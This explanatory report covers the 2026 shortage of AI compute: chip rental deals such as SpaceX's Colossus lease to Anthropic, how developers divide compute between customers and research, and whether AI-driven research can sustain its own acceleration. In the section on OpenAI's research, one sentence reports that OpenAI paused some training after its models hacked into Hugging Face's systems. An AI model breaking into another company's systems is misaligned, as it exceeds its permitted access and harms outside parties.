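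Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose money by cutting off the AI developers they supply. Amazon and Google earn rent from Anthropic, and Amazon also owns part of it. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier. In ordinary times, when supply is short, these companies are more likely to keep the newest chips for themselves than to cut off a customer.

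Renting also limits which chips a developer can reassign. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to Azure customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't control and so can't switch to research. According to Epoch AI, these machines may add as much as 25 percent to the compute that runs OpenAI's models. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude, and these chips made up roughly 10 percent of its compute in 2025.

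Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and put them in data centres that only it uses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the first large deal. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company, which buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chips will go into five new data centres that Anthropic leases through a firm called Fluidstack. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, and Google has made a similar promise about Fluidstack's rent. The deal gives Anthropic more say over how it uses the hardware, but Broadcom could take over the chip lease if Anthropic defaulted, and Google could take over the building at one site if Fluidstack defaulted.

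### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI, which SpaceX had by then taken over, had built the site to develop its competing model, Grok. Anthropic also rented part of the newer Colossus 2. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers.

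SpaceX, which had moved its training to Colossus 2, told investors that renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic let it earn money from unused capacity. Bloomberg also found a technical reason. According to a summary of its reporting in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. These problems are serious for a large training run but matter much less for serving users, which doesn't require all the chips to work together.

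SpaceX also needed the income. Its AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Anthropic's original rent of $1.25 billion a month was more than the AI business's revenue for the whole quarter.

SpaceX did not want to give up the chips for long, however. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, quotes Musk's explanation that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". The two companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the first date on which either can leave. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* gives the later terms:

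| | Terms in May 2026 | Terms by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the agreements run to 2029 | nearly $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date to give notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The notice period would protect Anthropic if SpaceX wanted its chips back during a contest of a few weeks, but in a contest that lasted a year, Anthropic could lose all of this capacity before the end. A contract also can't guarantee that a site will keep running. In July 2026, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令*, a lawsuit sought a court order shutting down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2 because SpaceX lacked the necessary permits.

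Most of Anthropic's other commitments are harder to escape. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an early version of the filing, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of this or had to pay it even if it didn't use the capacity. By 10 November, its total commitments had reached about $900.9 billion, including the maximum payments to SpaceX. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no such commitments.

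### How severe is the shortage?

Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. It compares this with two measures of demand that have each grown about tenfold in a year. One is the number of tokens Google processes. The other is the research group Exponential View's estimate for all providers, about 5 billion tokens a second.

Neither measure shows how busy the chips are. Google's count very likely includes input tokens as well as output tokens. If Exponential View's count does too, and there are eight input tokens for each output token, models generate about 560 million output tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 racks could generate 20 billion a second with Kimi K2.6 at short context, so actual output would be less than 3 percent of capacity. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the share would be about 8 percent. If demand grew tenfold a year and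 capacity grew 3.4-fold, demand starting at 3 percent of capacity would take more than three years to catch up.

A shortage can still exist because developers run larger models than Kimi K2.6, use many of their chips for research and training, and need enough capacity for the busiest hours. But the token counts can't show how severe it is, because a token from a small model summarizing Google search results counts the same as a token from a large model working on a program. If most of the tenfold growth in tokens comes from small models, the compute needed has grown much less than tenfold.

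Epoch AI also estimates demand from the world's software engineers if all those who work with AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. The estimate ranges from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. At the longest contexts, the racks could produce far less than the upper figure. But that figure assumes every employer would match the $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers. That is about $75,000 per engineer a year, which few employers would pay.

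Prices are better evidence of scarcity. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, as one would expect for an ageing chip. But by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, the price of GPU time had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much.

The original SpaceX deal suggests that Anthropic was willing to pay well above the usual rate. It covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. In August 2025, a GB200 cost about $3.30 an hour on a three-year contract and an H100 only $1.30. Even if every chip had been a GB200, Anthropic would have paid 60 percent more than the three-year rate. Part of the difference may pay for the short commitment, storage and networking.

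The amount Anthropic earned per dollar spent on compute also rose, from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply. It has good reason to stress demand when selling shares, but Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that the company limited use at peak hours, which supports the claim.

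Some of this shortage was Anthropic's own choice. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it is better to lose some customers than to go bankrupt if demand falls short of the forecast. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thinks this caution will hurt the company. Anthropic's later commitments suggest it has changed its mind about how much to buy.

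### What could end the shortage

Better models and software could close much of the gap between supply and demand. If they cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, and hardware capacity grows 3.4-fold, the world can produce about ten times as many results of the same quality each year, which matches the growth in token counts.

But many customers move to the newest models, which have become more expensive to run, and lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource as it becomes cheaper to use. Revenue figures support this account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).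 Revenue measures demand better than token counts in one respect, because it gives little weight to cheap text from small models, but it also rises when a shortage lets providers charge more.

New supply is arriving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks a lack of money is unlikely to delay construction in the near term, because lenders have been willing to finance sites on the basis of Anthropic's promised payments. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the companies that build most of the capacity (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were together on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026.

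The shortage could also end if demand grows less than expected. Once fully delivered, Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an estimated average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic warns that its profit margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. If its sales stopped growing, it would have spare chips that it still had to pay for. A continued shortage of capacity for the largest models looks more likely for 2027, because memory makers expect supply to remain tight and demand has so far grown faster than developers planned for.

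### Could two developers end up with most of it?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Dylan Patel (2026) predicts in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that they will soon have more than half. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres to investors. The firm follows the industry closely, but it benefits when investors expect the boom to continue.

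Patel argues that the two companies can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. A megawatt of compute costs about $10 million to $15 million, presumably per year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Anthropic could therefore pay $25 million for a megawatt and still make a profit, but a company that earns only $20 million from it can't afford that price. He says that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for these two developers.

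If the world's stock of AI compute triples each year, two-thirds of the stock at the end of each year is new. A third of the new compute in 2026 would raise OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the stock from about 17 percent to 28 percent. To hold half by the end of 2028, as forecast, they would then need about 53 percent of all new compute in both 2027 and 2028.

Epoch AI is more cautious. In its simple illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. They would pass half in early 2029 if they had 20 percent at the end of 2025, and about a year later if they had 15 percent. Epoch AI does not expect such growth to continue automatically. Once the two companies use most of the world's compute, they can't keep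 growing faster than the total. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

Epoch AI and Patel agree on the direction, but their views aren't fully independent because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for rental prices and for how Google and Meta divide their chips.

Patel's faster timetable depends on the shortage continuing. If compute became plentiful, competition would push down what OpenAI and Anthropic earn per megawatt, and they would have less advantage in bidding for more compute. The timetable also depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft continuing to rent out chips that they could use for their own models. Google already keeps about half of its machine-learning compute out of its cloud business. If its own models began to earn as much per megawatt as Anthropic's,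 it would have little reason to rent the rest to a competitor.

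## How do developers divide their compute when they cannot quickly add more?

A developer that can't get more chips for months has to decide how to use the chips it has. It can serve customers, run its own AI agents on internal work, run experiments to test ideas for future models, or train the next model. It can also rent its chips out, as SpaceX does. Serving customers and running agents are both inference, and experiments and training include a good deal of it too.

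### Equal value at the margin

Economists have a simple rule for dividing a fixed stock of anything among competing uses. The owner should keep moving it to the use where one more unit is worth most, until one more unit is worth the same everywhere. If V₁(c₁) is the value of giving c₁ megawatts of compute to customers, V₂(c₂) the value of giving c₂ megawatts to experiments, and so on, the best division of a fixed total satisfies:

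V₁′(c₁) = V₂′(c₂) = V₃′(c₃) = V₄′(c₄)

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can decide how to divide it by comparing the value of the last megawatt in each use. Suppose the last megawatt serving customers brings in $30 million a year, and one more megawatt of experiments would be worth $40 million a year. Moving a megawatt from customers to experiments then gains $10 million a year. As the developer moves more, it has to turn away better-paying customers and start less promising experiments, so the two values converge. Average revenue per megawatt can be misleading, because a developer that earns a lot per megawatt overall may lose very little by cutting back its free users.

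In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, the historian Chris Miller raises the question of compute's marginal benefit. Developers can only guess at that benefit for research, because an experiment may produce a benefit months later or never, while a customer's payment shows up in this month's accounts.

Revenue also pays for the next chips. In the same interview, Heim says a shortage of compute can perpetuate itself, because a developer that can support only one million users instead of ten million collects less data and money, and so can buy fewer chips for its next round of training. A megawatt that serves customers is therefore worth more than the sales it brings in today, particularly to a developer that depends on those sales to expand.

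A developer may have promised the output of some of its chips by contract, so it cannot use them for anything else. Customers without contracts also limit its choices, because they can leave. If the developer cuts their service for a month to speed up research, it may not get them back.

Fear of a rival's next model, by contrast, pushes developers to put more compute toward research. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer that believes this may put far more compute into research than its current sales would justify.

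### What developers spend on each use

The earliest detailed figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI took them from reports in The Information and The New York Times, which gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI spread over several years. A later Epoch AI article put all research and development compute at about $5 billion. This is about $1 billion more than the training and research figures combined, presumably because it counts more of the spread-out cost in 2024. Inference made up 26 percent of total compute spending using the higher research and development figure and 31 percent using the lower one.

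Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its research money on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* reports that about $19 billion of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to research and development. The journalist Ed Zitron published the figures and the Financial Times confirmed them, but they include costs other than compute, so they don't show how OpenAI divided its compute.

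Anthropic's S-1 is better evidence because the company itself disclosed the main amounts. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion was cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

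| Developer and period | Share spent on serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26 to 31 percent | Press reports, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44 percent | Disclosed totals, share calculated by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27 percent | Disclosed totals, share calculated by Tom's Hardware |
| Leading developers, mid-2026 | About 40 percent | Patel's estimate, without a published source |

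Free access would add up to 5 percentage points to Anthropic's share in 2025 and up to 7 in 2026.

Anthropic's spending on compute for paying customers more than doubled between the two periods, even as its share of total compute spending fell. Of the extra $6.6 billion that the company spent on compute, about a fifth went to serving paying customers and at least 70 percent to research, training and internal use. Because demand exceeded supply, a company interested only in that year's revenue would have used more of the new chips to serve customers. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but doesn't disclose how it divides that compute among them.

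These figures measure spending, and a dollar may buy more output on one type of chip than on another. They also understate how much inference developers do, because the accounts record reinforcement learning and the work of Anthropic's own agents as research.

### Is compute moving from customers to research?

In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel divided a typical developer's compute into 50 percent for research, 10 percent for developing the model and 40 percent for serving customers. He expected the share for customers to fall as models earn more, and thought it had already been falling for about three months. He thought most compute would end up running models as part of training.

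He infers from Anthropic's revenue that more of each new megawatt must now be going to research. Anthropic has been adding more compute each month, he says, but its annualised revenue is no longer growing by $25 billion a month.

But revenue growth can slow for other reasons. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second. He attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models being weaker than OpenAI's, and also mentions claims that customers use AI less in summer. If fewer customers wanted Claude, the chips serving them would have earned less even if none were moved to research. In the same interview, Patel complains that OpenAI had just stopped training for two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a steady shift to research at every developer.

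The S-1 is better evidence for his broader view than his own argument is. It shows that the share of compute for customers fell sharply over the previous year, though it doesn't give separate figures for the summer months he was talking about.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted an even greater concentration on research. It expected that once AI systems do most of the research, the leading developer would give 35 percent of its compute to experiments and 20 percent to synthetic data, and would need only 5 to 10 percent to run those systems.

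### Who lost compute in 2026

Developers rarely explain how they divide compute between research and customers, but in the spring of 2026 several had to ration what they sold. OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora. The app and website would end on 26 April and the API in September, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, reports that OpenAI did this partly to free compute for coding and business products that would run on a new model, code-named Spud. OpenAI's API traffic had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "some very tough trades" because it lacked compute.

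Anthropic kept its products but limited their use at peak times. In late March it reduced how many tokens users could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific Time on weekdays, and it temporarily offered them double usage at quieter times. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said rising demand had led the company to prioritize customers who used its own products and API.

Anthropic's service had also become unreliable. In the 90 days to 8 April, its API worked 98.95 percent of the time and was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99 percent that business customers usually expect, it would have been down for 13 minutes. The software company Retool moved its AI agent tool to OpenAI because of the outages, although its chief executive preferred Anthropic's model. The limits at peak hours seem to have lasted only until May. Anthropic lifted them when it rented Colossus 1, according to a summary of a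 software developer's video in *YouTube Summaries*.

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells the coding assistant Copilot, set new usage limits on 10 April. Users who reached them had to wait or switch to a different model. GitHub blamed rapid growth, intensive use and too many requests at once. Limits of this kind keep the service running for lighter users at the expense of the heaviest, though GitHub didn't name any group of customers it wanted to protect.

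Other companies used prices to ration compute. In early April, OpenAI began charging businesses for its coding agent, Codex, by the token instead of by the message, and introduced a $100 subscription for long coding sessions. It also changed the cheaper Plus plan to suit many short sessions rather than a few long ones.

In all these cases, the companies cut services that earned little for the compute they used, or the customers who used the most. None said it had taken compute from research to keep customers happy. OpenAI reportedly closed Sora to move compute from one group of customers to another.

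### How fast compute can move

Moving compute between similar Nvidia chips can be quick. The developer stops sending new requests to a group of machines, waits for current answers to finish, and loads different software or a different model. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 has 500 gigabytes of weights, which take 50 seconds to load from storage that delivers 10 gigabytes a second. The machines bring in no revenue during the changeover. They may also lose the caches of users' conversations, so other machines have to reprocess those conversations from the beginning.

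Moving work to a different type of chip takes much longer, because engineers have to adapt the software and check that the model gives equally good answers. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and has ordered chips from AMD. According to *YouTube Summaries*, Anthropic's researchers prefer Nvidia's software, so the company runs as much customer traffic as it can on TPUs and Trainium chips to leave Nvidia's for research. If that account is right, Anthropic can free Nvidia chips for research without turning customers away, as long as it has other chips to spare.

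The network between data centres limits which research jobs can use compute taken from customers. Patel estimates that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts at one site, for about two months, for the first and largest stage of training its Mythos model, although it had gigawatts in total. A run like that is difficult to split between sites, so compute taken from customers at several data centres may be useless for training a large model. It can still run agents, small experiments and the stage of reinforcement learning in which the model generates responses.

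Promises to customers can prevent a developer from reassigning chips for months. For example, Patel says OpenAI has an exclusive contract with the trading firm Jane Street for an especially fast version of GPT-5.6.

Developers probably lose the least revenue by reassigning chips that customers leave idle at night. Anthropic's peak hours came to 30 hours a week, or 18 percent of the time. Heim wondered in the ChinaTalk interview whether developers run experiments when fewer people use ChatGPT. They would lose almost no revenue if the experiments could stop when customers came back.

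### What 100 megawatts would cost

When a developer takes compute from its customers, it gives up the revenue each megawatt would have earned. In March 2026, Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic would need about 4 more gigawatts to earn another $60 billion a year, or $15 million per megawatt. By August, he put the figure as high as $50 million.

The August figure must be annual too. At $3.30 an hour, a megawatt of GB200 chips rents for about $14 million a year, which is within the $10 million to $15 million that Patel gives as the cost.

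The $50 million estimate is uncertain, and Patel also mentions figures from $30 million to over $60 million in the same interview. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the estimate isn't too high. The company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent at most $3 billion on serving paying and free users, which is more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar of cost. At Patel's costs per megawatt, that ratio implies revenue of at least $54 million per megawatt.

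A developer that moves 100 megawatts from customers to research forgoes $5 billion a year, or about $96 million a week, if each megawatt would have earned $50 million a year. With Patel's lower and higher figures, the loss is $58 million or $115 million a week. The developer saves very little, because it usually has to pay for the chips anyway.

In exchange, it gets about 665 GB200 racks. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, those racks could keep about 200,000 agents generating text at once with inputs of 128,000 tokens each, or over 7 million with short inputs.

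The true loss would be smaller at first, because the developer would begin with free users and customers who pay little for heavy use. It would grow if customers left for good.

Renting more chips, where any are available, would usually be cheaper than turning customers away. Patel says that SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, so 100 megawatts would cost $48 million to $77 million a week. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that in a single quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than long-term capacity. A developer would therefore cut off well-paying customers mainly when it can't rent what it needs in time.

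Moving 100 megawatts to research would cost about $96 million a week, but falling behind a rival can cost more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week, so it would lose $129 million a week if a better competing model took a tenth of that. Moving the 100 megawatts for four weeks would cost $385 million, which Anthropic would recover if the move shortened the period of lost revenue by three weeks.

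Spread across all of Anthropic's research, 100 megawatts would probably not save three weeks, because it is only about 2 percent of the more than 5 gigawatts that Patel expects the company to have by the end of 2026. It could save that much time if one important job were waiting for chips, such as the final training run of a model that was otherwise ready. Taking 200 megawatts from customers for two months, enough for the first stage of training a model like Mythos, would cost about $1.7 billion at $50 million per megawatt a year.

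Anthropic could afford this, as Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but its operating results leave little room for such decisions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, in the second quarter but still had an operating loss for the half-year.

Much larger shifts would be harder to justify to investors. Patel's interviewer asks him to imagine a developer with 20 gigawatts that raises the share of its compute used for training from 60 to 70 percent. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year by then, the company would give up $200 billion a year. Patel thinks executives and boards would still choose research because they expect more advanced AI to be worth far more.

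Anthropic's shareholders may have little chance to object, because Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as leaving the founders largely in control through a special class of shares.

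## Does more inference capacity let a developer pull ahead in AI research?

A developer that moves chips from customers to research is usually betting that AI agents will find better ways to build and run AI. If they succeed, the same chips can run more or better agents, which can find further improvements. People call this recursive self-improvement but define it differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask when the process would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no people or chips. A developer could pull ahead of its rivals before reaching either point.

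### The steps of the loop

More capacity lets a developer run more research agents, but this helps only if the agents have useful work and people can direct and check it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a mix of tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. More efficient software gives the developer more AI labour from each chip, while a more capable model shrinks the share of human-only tasks. Since research needs both kinds of task, a developer that keeps adding agents without adding people gains less from each additional agent.

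The output of AI research agents grows more slowly than their number, because agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Economists represent this with an exponent, λ, on research effort. With λ = 0.5, for example, a hundred times the effort brings ten times the progress. The easiest discoveries also tend to come first, so agents working on their own may soon run out of easy gains.

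The improvements must also make the developer's chips more productive. Agents probably do best where a computer can easily check the result, as with software that makes inference faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such gains can be quite limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, rewriting it can at most double its output. Other discoveries help only in training runs larger than the developer can carry out.

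Finally, the gains have to outpace the rising difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. If A is the efficiency of a developer's algorithms and C is the capability of its models, progress sustains its own acceleration when:

(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of C on new discoveries) × (effect of A on C) > 1

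In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the first term is well below 1 because each discovery makes the next one harder. AI adds the product of the other two terms. If either is close to zero, the loop has little effect, however large the other is.

### Can agents make up for a lack of experiments?

An idea for a better model is of little use until someone tests it, and testing requires chips. If a developer ran a million AI researchers but had no additional chips for experiments, most of the researchers might end up waiting for results.

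How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. At σ = 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and additional researchers add nothing. Between 0 and 1, additional researchers help up to a limit, and at 1 or above there is no limit. The table applies the standard formula, with both inputs given equal weight and experiment compute held fixed.

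| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from developers' choices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if the two are good substitutes, developers should have started using far more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu compared relative prices with the ratio of research compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. From 27 observations, one for each company and year, they estimated σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and compute easy to substitute.

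Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute. As models grow, each of these experiments needs more compute, so the same chips can run fewer of them. With this change, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers add nothing.

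Neither estimate is reliable. Developers rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards. When they calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

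Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought answers the bottleneck objection in a post that Whitfill and Wu cite, arguing that a shortage of experiments would slow the loop late rather than early, because better researchers can choose more promising experiments, test ideas on smaller models and abandon failures sooner. The table partly supports him. At σ = 0.8, a tenfold increase in labour achieves almost as much as it would at σ = 1, and the ceiling only matters much later. But if σ is close to zero, the shortage slows the loop from the start.

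The objection concerns a developer with a fixed stock of chips. A competitor with twice as many chips can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments. Once agents do most of the research labour, this doubles its research effort in Whitfill and Wu's first model, whatever the value of σ. So if experiments are hard to replace, a small developer will struggle to make up for its lack of chips with clever ideas, and a large one should not spend all its spare capacity on agents.

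### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

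Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August and led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the work had reached AL5. Claude had led under 1 percent in February according to Mint, or 1 percent in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The index measures who does the work, so it can't show how much sooner the work gets done.

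Anthropic also reported about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack could run 300 long-context agents using Kimi K2.6. At that rate, 30,000 agents would need roughly 100 racks, which draw about 15 megawatts. Even if each Claude agent needed ten times as much hardware, the total would be 150 megawatts, about a tenth of the 1.4 gigawatts that Anthropic reportedly had at the end of 2025. This estimate excludes the experiments that agents start and any agents on other platforms.

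People seem to be a tighter limit on AI research than chips. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an internal Anthropic study from October found that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. More chips would do little to shorten that wait. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the work of setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half of the working week. By August, employees' agents were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked, though running time doesn't measure useful output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human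 code review has become a bottleneck.

In a September post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also said, in an early September post, that it had paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Spare capacity does not speed up research during a pause like that.

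OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it was at most 1 percent at the start of the year. OpenAI didn't give the current share.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

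### How much faster is research going?

The highest estimates come from the developers' own staff. Anthropic employees reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, warns that calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get, and that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety group, calls for a third party to survey or interview staff and managers instead.

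Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Models don't necessarily improve at the same rate as researchers' productivity, and Anthropic concluded in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress. METR studied the company from the inside between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR used Anthropic's internal benchmark index and found that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of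 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and did not think that growth in compute explained it. On those figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, although the interval is wide enough to allow a doubling.

METR's result is the best available, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

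### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that raising the index by one point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient, and that finding them takes about 15 percent more research effort. The feedback loop between better models and faster research can therefore sustain itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

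Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over that period, as the staff survey suggests, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. With a twofold gain, each point would have raised productivity by about 4 percent. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger. The lead author and one co-author work at METR, so their analysis isn't fully independent of METR's study of Anthropic.

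They also describe how to estimate the gain using the share of its research budget that a developer spends on running agents. They multiply this share by a number that measures how much improving the models helps compared with running more copies. Estimates of this number from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a developer would have to spend about half of its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold. No developer publishes what share of its budget it spends this way.

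A loop that falls short of the threshold can still speed up research considerably. At 9 percent per point, each improvement leads to further improvements about 56 percent as large, and the whole series adds up to about 2.3 times the original improvement. At 4 percent, the total is about 1.4 times. METR's results imply 1.7 times for AI alone, but that figure rests on a single year of progress on benchmarks.

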